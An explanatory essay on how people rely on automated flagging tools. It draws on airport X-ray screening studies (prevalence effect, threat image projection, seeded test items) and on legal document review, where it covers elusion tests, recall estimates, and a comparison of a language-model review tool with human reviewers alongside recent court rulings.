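At an airport checkpoint, a screener examines an X-ray image of each bag and decides within seconds whether it might contain a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Screeners almost never see a real bomb. If a screener suspects a prohibited item, a colleague typically opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019). Many airports allow at most 15 seconds per image, and European rules require a break after about 20 minutes.

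Software can help screeners by drawing red frames around areas that may contain explosives. According to CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, such software is standard for checked baggage and increasingly common for cabin bags. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report that advanced systems for cabin bags flag 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of other bags. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, reported that airports were also testing software that detects guns and knives. If a checkpoint has only the explosives software, screeners cannot treat the absence of a frame as evidence that a bag contains no knives.

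### Why people miss rare threats

Screeners can miss threats because threats are rare, even without a flagging tool to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures, much like the objects in a crowded bag. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

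Missing rare targets in X-ray images differs from the vigilance decrement on Mackworth's clock, where a skip of the hand was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the person decides to stop searching. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and pass images as clear sooner. They also become more reluctant to report a target, which reduces both hits and false alarms.

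Some of these misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last response, which suggests that they had sometimes answered too quickly and noticed the target a moment later. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect, possibly because its task was easy. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the effect in trained radiologists and security officers, so experience doesn't remove it.

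People looking for common threats can still miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A flagging tool could cause a prevalence effect of its own by making threats rarer among the bags it leaves unflagged. Suppose 3% of bags contain a threat, and a tool flags 75% of the threats and 9% of the harmless bags. Only about 0.8% of the unflagged bags then contain a threat. If the tool's recall rises to 95%, that share falls to about 0.2%, even if its false alarms double. A screener might then search unflagged bags less thoroughly because she so rarely finds anything in them, whatever she thinks of the tool. In laboratory searches,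 people do miss more targets when a cue indicates that a target is unlikely.

### How screeners treat unmarked bags

Huegli and colleagues tested this kind of aid on 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb and 32 contained a gun or knife. One group judged uncluttered images without the aid, a second judged uncluttered images with it, and a third judged cluttered images with it. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and wrongly marked 34 harmless images. The researchers told the screeners how often the aid made each kind of error.

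Screeners using the aid missed 60% of the bombs it left unmarked in uncluttered images and 82% in cluttered ones. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to over-reliance, but the bombs were also hard to find without an aid. In uncluttered images, screeners with the aid found about 54% of all the bombs, and those without it found fewer. People without an aid may therefore have missed the four unmarked bombs about as often, but the paper doesn't compare the groups on those four. The higher miss rate in cluttered images could also reflect harder images rather than greater reliance, since nobody examined those images without an aid.

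The screeners also cleared 42% of the bombs that the aid had correctly marked in uncluttered images and 54% of those in cluttered ones. As a result, screeners and the aid together found about 54% of the bombs in uncluttered images and 39% in cluttered ones, although the aid alone had marked 75%. The aid's precision was only 26%, so screeners had reason to doubt its marks. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had already found a similar pattern among 122 screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. When precision was 30%, screeners ignored about half of the correct marks on difficult targets.

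Screeners did much better in a later experiment with bombs that were easier to recognise. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 99 screeners with an aid that marked 48 of 64 bombs. The three groups found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, so even if they found every marked one, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 unmarked ones. Bombs were also more common, at 12% of images rather than 4%, which may have kept people searching.

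In some groups, the aid also marked a harmless spot in bags where it had missed a gun or knife. These groups' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower than that of a group whose false marks were all on harmless bags. The researchers suggest that the misplaced marks led screeners to stop searching, but response times did not differ between the groups.

There is little evidence that screeners clear unmarked bags faster with an aid. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* predicts that people will stop searching sooner when an aid reports no target. But in the 2022 experiment, screeners took about as long on average over uncluttered harmless images with the aid as without it. That average includes images with false marks, which may have taken longer to judge and hidden some time saved on unmarked ones. Answers to a questionnaire about trust did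 not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance, so they would not have identified the people who relied on the aid most.

### Advisory marks and automatic decisions

Because screeners dismissed so many correct marks, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every marked bag to a further search, as Hättenschwiler and colleagues had suggested earlier. Screeners would then judge only the unmarked bags. An airport could go further and let the software clear those bags automatically.

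The 2022 results allow a rough comparison of these options if we assume that a further search always finds the bomb and that screeners examine unmarked bags equally carefully whether or not they also judge the marked ones.

| Bombs stopped, out of 16 | Uncluttered images | Cluttered images |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners judge every bag, with marks as advice | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Marked bags get a further search, screeners judge the rest | 13.6 | 12.7 |
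| Marked bags get a further search, software clears the rest | 12 | 12 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer letting screeners overrule the marks, which means staff must search all 34 bags with false marks. Automatically clearing unmarked bags would miss only one or two more bombs, but it would let every gun and knife through, because this aid looked only for explosives.

Automatic clearing is more plausible when the software looks for a wider range of items. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares human inspectors with a contraband detector on 33,819 images, which an expert re-judged. The software wrongly cleared 339 images that the inspectors had rightly rejected, while the inspectors wrongly cleared 840 that the software had rightly rejected. These figures imply a recall of 96% for the software and 90% for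 the inspectors.

Automatic clearing would have spared the inspectors 61% of the images, but it would have let through the 339 bags that they had caught, about 1.6% of those the software cleared. If every rejected bag gets a further search, relying on the software alone would also mean searching 39% of bags rather than the 27% that the inspectors rejected. Whether automatic clearing is worthwhile depends on what the 339 bags contained, since missing a bomb is more harmful than missing a forgotten lighter.

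### How threat image projection works

Airports need to know how well their human screeners search. In a covert test, the airport sends someone to the checkpoint with a real prohibited item. These tests are realistic but slow, so many airports also use threat image projection, which secretly adds pictures of threats to the X-ray images of real bags.

The system selects between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags and inserts a picture of a threat from its library at a random position in the X-ray image, so the screener sees a threat that isn't in the bag. If she presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows her whether it had added a picture. If it had, she examines the bag again without the picture. Otherwise, a colleague searches the bag.

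The system records each projection as a hit or a miss under the screener's user ID, and the airport calculates her hit rate, often every six months. In the EU, screeners whose rate is too low must take extra training, and at many airports they must also pass a test before they can resume screening. But the hit rate doesn't account for false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score.

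Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport carried out only about 1,200 relevant covert tests in that time. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on the projected images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

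### Seeded items must be unflagged

The projected threats are seeded items, but the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosives detection. The hit rates therefore measure how well people searched, not whether they relied on a tool.

A seeded item measures reliance only if the tool leaves it unflagged. If the tool flags the item, finding it shows compliance, meaning that the screener responded to the flag. Combining both kinds in one score can hide neglect of unflagged items. Suppose an airport seeds 100 threats and its software flags 75 of them. One screener finds 72 of the flagged threats and 5 of the 25 unflagged ones. Another finds 60 flagged and 17 unflagged. Both find 77% of the threats, but the first screener misses 80% of the unflagged ones and the second misses 32%.

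An airport can obtain unflagged test items by running the tool on every seeded image and using only those it misses, or by hiding the tool's flags on some of the seeded images. Hiding flags provides as many test items as the airport wants, but those items may be easier to see than the threats the tool misses, so screeners could appear more careful than they are.

As in the mammography studies, the airport also has to check how often screeners find the same items without the tool, because some threats are hard to recognise with or without it.

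### How many seeded items a test needs

Suppose a screener finds 16 of 20 unflagged seeded items, or 80%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the detection rate and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about nine percentage points. Her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so 20 items are too few to tell a careful screener from a rather careless one.

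Detecting a change takes many more items. Suppose her true detection rate falls from 90% to 80% after the airport installs a tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the airport needs about 200 items in each period:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

In Buser and colleagues' data, a screener saw an average of 345 projections every six months. If a tool with 75% recall had flagged that share of them, it would have left about 86 unflagged, and collecting 200 unflagged ones would have taken around 14 months. With 90% recall, it would have taken nearly three years. With ordinary seeding, measuring reliance therefore takes longer as the tool's recall rises, unless the airport selects items the tool doesn't flag.

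Testing a whole team is faster. At the same rate, 100 screeners with the 75% tool would see 200 unflagged items in less than a week. The team would need somewhat more than 200, because several answers from one person tell us less about the team than the same number from different people. A team average can also hide the fact that one person has stopped looking.

Comparing individual screeners also requires many projections. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. In the earlier years, about 100 projections per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projections in a half-year, and many screeners saw fewer.

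### Recognisable fakes and familiar images

If screeners can recognise a projection by its odd appearance, finding it is weak evidence of how they search for real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the picture had visible flaws or because the situation was implausible. In a test of reliance on an AI's flags, unrealistic projections could make neglect of unflagged images look rarer than it is, because a visible flaw can attract attention just as a flag does.

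Riz à Porta and colleagues reply that most projections look realistic and that the scores still distinguish better screeners from worse ones. The covert tests support their claim about the scores. The researchers also suggest preparing complete images of bags with threats in advance, so that experts can remove the unconvincing images. This works only where the screener can't see the real bag, which would not match the image.

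Another objection is that seeding raises prevalence and so changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Airports partly intend this, because frequent threats and feedback should counteract the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to remedy that effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

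An airport that plants test images all the time measures its staff under their normal working conditions. If a hospital plants images for only one month to measure reliance, its radiologists may search more carefully that month than afterwards. It could plant fewer images over a longer period and withhold feedback until the end. Immediate feedback on unflagged images would teach radiologists that the tool misses things, which may be good training but would change the reliance being measured. It would also make the residual rate seem higher to them than it is, because most of the misses they learned about would be ones the hospital had planted.

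Feedback can also create a new kind of reliance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They recommend frequent covert tests to remind screeners that a threat may be real.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the test images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years and passed 90% in the later periods. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but a screener who saw the average number of projections over the four years would have seen about 2,760, from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each. Each object also appeared in four images, taken from different angles. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from familiarity with the images and how much from greater skill.

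They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between screeners. Replacing them makes it harder to track reliance over time, because a fall in the hit rate could then result from harder images rather than less careful screeners. To separate the two causes, an airport could keep some unflagged items in reserve, show each screener a given item only once, and randomly assign the items to the periods before and after a change in the tool.

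## Legal document review and sampling the discarded pile

In a US lawsuit, each side must search its own records and hand over the relevant documents the other side requested. A large company may have a million emails and files, far more than its lawyers can read. Software therefore ranks or classifies the documents, people read some or all of those it selects, and nobody reads the rest.

In legal document review, both sides and the judge know that people will skip most of the collection, whereas an airport screener who ignores unmarked bags is breaking the rules. The two sides argue about how many relevant documents remain in the discarded pile. The party doing the search has less reason to worry about this than its opponent, because a damaging email that stays in the pile can't hurt it in court. The opponent will therefore want more than the searching party's word that the search went well.

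### Two lawyers who expected to find 75%

Lawyers can also misjudge a search they want to succeed. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers had about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages, and IBM software that searched them for chosen words. They made 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. For each request, the lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they thought they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

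For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a sample of the whole database would have contained very few relevant ones. They instead sampled parts of the unretrieved material where they expected to find more. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had missed them. On average, the searches had found at most about 20% of the relevant documents.

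The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because 79% of the documents they received were relevant and they never saw the others. Many of the missing documents used unexpected words. For example, people who might be to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation", although its critics used the word "accident". The researchers spent over 40 hours tracing the various names for one technical term, and stopped only because they ran out of time. When the lawyers did five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance.

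The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, so few parties could afford to check their own searches this way.

### How courts came to accept unread documents

In technology-assisted review, software learns from documents people have marked relevant or irrelevant, then ranks the rest. Some versions update the ranking as people read. Reviewers can stop when relevant documents become so rare that finding another isn't worth the cost, much as in the break-even rule for checking.

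*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this method with people reading every document. It used data from the 2009 Legal Track, in which teams searched 569,034 emails. Two teams using technology-assisted review achieved better results than the track's official assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar for both methods and the software's main advantage was precision. The human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. But the software results come from two successful teams, so they may be better than what the method usually achieves.

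Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* records that Judge Andrew Peck cited this article in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Winston Taylor's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) quotes Peck's conclusion in that case that computer-assisted review "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases", and treats the decision and his 2015 ruling in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* as the turning point for the technology. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, the discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger explains that Peck considered whether the process was reasonable in these decisions and didn't set a numerical target. She adds that lawyers have generally been able to defend a recall of 70% to 80%.

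### The elusion test

The searching party can estimate how many relevant documents remain in the discarded pile by reading a random sample of it. Lawyers call this an elusion test, where elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Hunton's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that approved one for a keyword search. The searching party had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and its opponent could then ask for further searching.

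Suppose a company discards 900,000 documents, draws a random sample of 1,500 and finds that three are relevant. The residual rate is then about 0.2%, which suggests that the pile contains 1,800 relevant documents. With so few found, this estimate is imprecise, since another sample might have contained one or six. The 95% interval runs from roughly 370 to 5,260 documents. Only one sample in 40 would have three or fewer relevant documents if the pile contained 5,260, or three or more if it contained 370.

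Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the company found elsewhere.

| | Fewest missed | Estimate | Most missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the pile | 370 | 1,800 | 5,260 |
| Recall if the company found 20,000 | 98% | 92% | 79% |
| Recall if the company found 1,000 | 73% | 36% | 16% |

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the company read 6,000 discarded documents and found 12 relevant ones, it would still estimate that the discarded pile held 1,800 relevant documents. With 20,000 relevant documents already found, recall would be between 86% and 96%.

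Real tests have similar uncertainty. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, FindLaw reports, one party had excluded 590,706 documents. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, which it handed over. That implies about 490 missed documents, with a range of about 60 to 1,780. Sidley says such tests typically use between 1,000 and 2,400 documents and aim for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 0.2% of the discarded documents are relevant, that margin is ten times the rate being measured. The true margin is narrower when relevant documents are this rare, but if a sample of 2,400 contained five, the high estimate of the number missed would still be about seven times the low one.

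### A clean pile and poor recall

The last two rows of the table have the same sample and residual rate (0.2%), but recall is 92% in the first and 36% in the second because the second collection had far fewer relevant documents.

A limit on the residual rate alone can therefore be very lenient. In *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case over AI training, the parties agreed in July 2026 that the residual rate should not exceed 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the example above, a 3% residual rate would leave 27,000 relevant documents in the discarded pile, so a company that had found 20,000 would have a recall of only 43%. At the 2009 Legal Track, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were relevant to a given topic, so software that discarded emails at random would have met a 3% limit on every topic.

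The Cerebras agreement partly guards against this by requiring the party using AI to also report recall, precision and prevalence, as Twigger explains. Sidley reports that the two sides in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disputed whether recall or the residual rate was the right measure of a search.

### Errors by the people who judge the sample

These calculations assume that whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant document. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* states this assumption in its example, where three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 imply a recall of 83% to 99%, provided that the reviewers judge the sample with perfect accuracy.

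Suppose the reviewers miss a third of the relevant documents they read. They found three in the sample of 1,500, so it probably contained four or five, and the estimate for the discarded pile rises from 1,800 to 2,700. That error alone would lower recall from 92% to 88%. But if the same reviewers also read the 100,000 documents the software selected, the 20,000 relevant documents they found there are only two-thirds of the actual 30,000. Actual recall is then about 61%, because reviewers read and rejected 10,000 relevant documents that were never in the discarded pile.

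Reviewers can also make the search look worse than it was by wrongly marking irrelevant documents as relevant. If a reviewer does this with one irrelevant document in 1,000, a sample of 1,500 will contain an average of about 1.5 false finds, which could be half of the three finds.

Reviewers' expectations can add to these errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of bias when reviewers know that every document in the sample was originally judged irrelevant. They may trust the earlier decision instead of checking it. To avoid this, a company can hide where the documents came from, as Blair and Maron did, for example by mixing them with documents the software selected. If some of the added documents are known to be relevant, they also serve as seeded items, and the company can count how many the reviewer misses.

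### Language models compared with a review team

Tools built on language models can classify documents from written instructions, without first learning from examples people have marked. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues argue in *Prompting Change with GenAI* that lawyers need empirical data to judge whether such tools are useful and whether they could defend using them. They also describe a proof-of-concept study.

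In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison based on 45,004 documents from the archive of a US opioid manufacturer. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for certain drug regulations. One lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's aiR, a language-model tool. Separately, 24 reviewers worked with Relativity's older active-learning software, which ranked documents based on their decisions. An expert who didn't know the results judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and found 73 relevant. The table combines figures from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron) and *Results Are In* (Keeling).

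| | Language model | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |
| Residual rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human work | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

With a residual rate of about 3%, the review team would have barely met the limit in the Cerebras agreement while missing more than a third of the relevant documents.

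Cormack and Grossman, who developed a rival method of technology-assisted review, dispute that the language model was better at finding documents. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer agreed, while the language model's selections counted without a reviewer's agreement. The researchers therefore recalculated recall for both tools with and without the reviewers' decisions.

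| Recall | Language model | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Every selected document counts | 88% | 97% |
| A reviewer must also have marked it relevant | 60% | 64% |

The active-learning software reached 97% by selecting 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and only about one in eleven of those was relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the tool this way would usually cost too much. Their comparison suggests that the two tools have similar ability, but the language model needs much less labour. They don't know what it costs to run, because Relativity wouldn't disclose its overage charges.

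The study covers one lawsuit and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Opioid litigation has had heavy press coverage, and Cormack and Grossman caution that the results may not carry over to less publicised cases.

### How a check reported 100% recall

According to Cameron, the review team had also sampled the documents it had set aside, in the standard way, and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The expert's sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%.

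Cormack and Grossman's recalculation shows that the software had selected about 97% of the relevant documents, so the pile it left unread contained few of them. Reviewers then rejected about a third of the relevant documents they opened. In the formula for team recall, R was 0.97, a was about 0.66 and v was zero, which gives 0.64. The check covered only the unread pile, so it missed the relevant documents that reviewers had rejected, which made up most of the loss. Cameron adds that each wrong rejection went back to the software as a training example.

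A sample of everything that a party doesn't hand over would include these rejected documents. The elusion test that Sidley describes samples both the documents that match no search term and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. It therefore measures what the whole process missed, whether the software or a person made the mistake.

Such a sample still can't show whether anyone paid attention. The Redgrave reviewers may have skimmed the documents, or read them carefully but understood the legal test differently from the expert. The disagreement went both ways, since the expert also rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had marked relevant. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement as the number of documents both sides called relevant, divided by the number that at least one did. Agreement between the reviewers and the expert was 0.32, and other studies of professional reviewers have reported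 between 0.16 and 0.35. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, agreement was 0.60 to 0.81.

A good result would be just as hard to interpret, because a careful team with a mediocre tool could miss the same number of documents as a careless team with an excellent one. Seeded items in each reviewer's normal queue would help to distinguish the two cases.

The expert also revised some of the judgements used as the standard. When Redgrave later showed him the language model's reasoning on 151 close calls that he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron calls this automation bias, but nobody independently judged those documents, so the model's reasoning may have helped the expert notice evidence he had overlooked. The risk Cameron describes is still real, because a tool can influence the measurement of its own errors if the person judging a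 validation sample reads its reasons first.

### What a party must disclose

According to Winston Taylor, by the end of 2025 no US court had ruled it reasonable to use a language model to decide which documents are relevant. On 30 June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler allowed LinkedIn to use the AI tool aiR in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal court to accept AI for the final decision on relevance. But the plaintiffs hadn't challenged that use, so the ruling gives little guidance on how accurate the AI must be.

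The plaintiffs had asked for LinkedIn's estimates of the residual rate, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) reports that the judge refused for two reasons. The parties' earlier agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, which she took to include language models. The plaintiffs had also failed to identify a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's search. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) quotes the rule that "mere speculation" isn't enough. This puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because the residual rate is one figure that could reveal a deficiency.

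LinkedIn also ran 25 keyword searches first and gave aiR only the documents that matched. The judge allowed this because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the keywords were too narrow, and running aiR on everything would have meant processing terabytes of data. But both steps can miss relevant documents. If keywords catch 80% of relevant documents and the AI catches 90% of those, the two steps together find 72%. A company that samples only the documents the AI rejected would estimate its recall at about 90%.

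As Twigger describes it, the Cerebras agreement deals with this problem by requiring a party to sample both the documents that match no search term and those the AI rejects. The party must also disclose its instructions to the AI and each change to them. Twigger says she would never have agreed to such terms, and suspects that the lawyers wanted to avoid fighting over each question separately.

Judges can encourage such agreements. According to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025), the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), another copyright case, said that the parties' plan for handling electronic documents should "meaningfully address validation procedures". The LinkedIn parties negotiated their agreement in 2023 without such terms for language models and never tried to amend it. LinkedIn's staff check samples of the documents aiR rejects, but the agreement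 doesn't entitle the plaintiffs to learn how many relevant ones the staff find.
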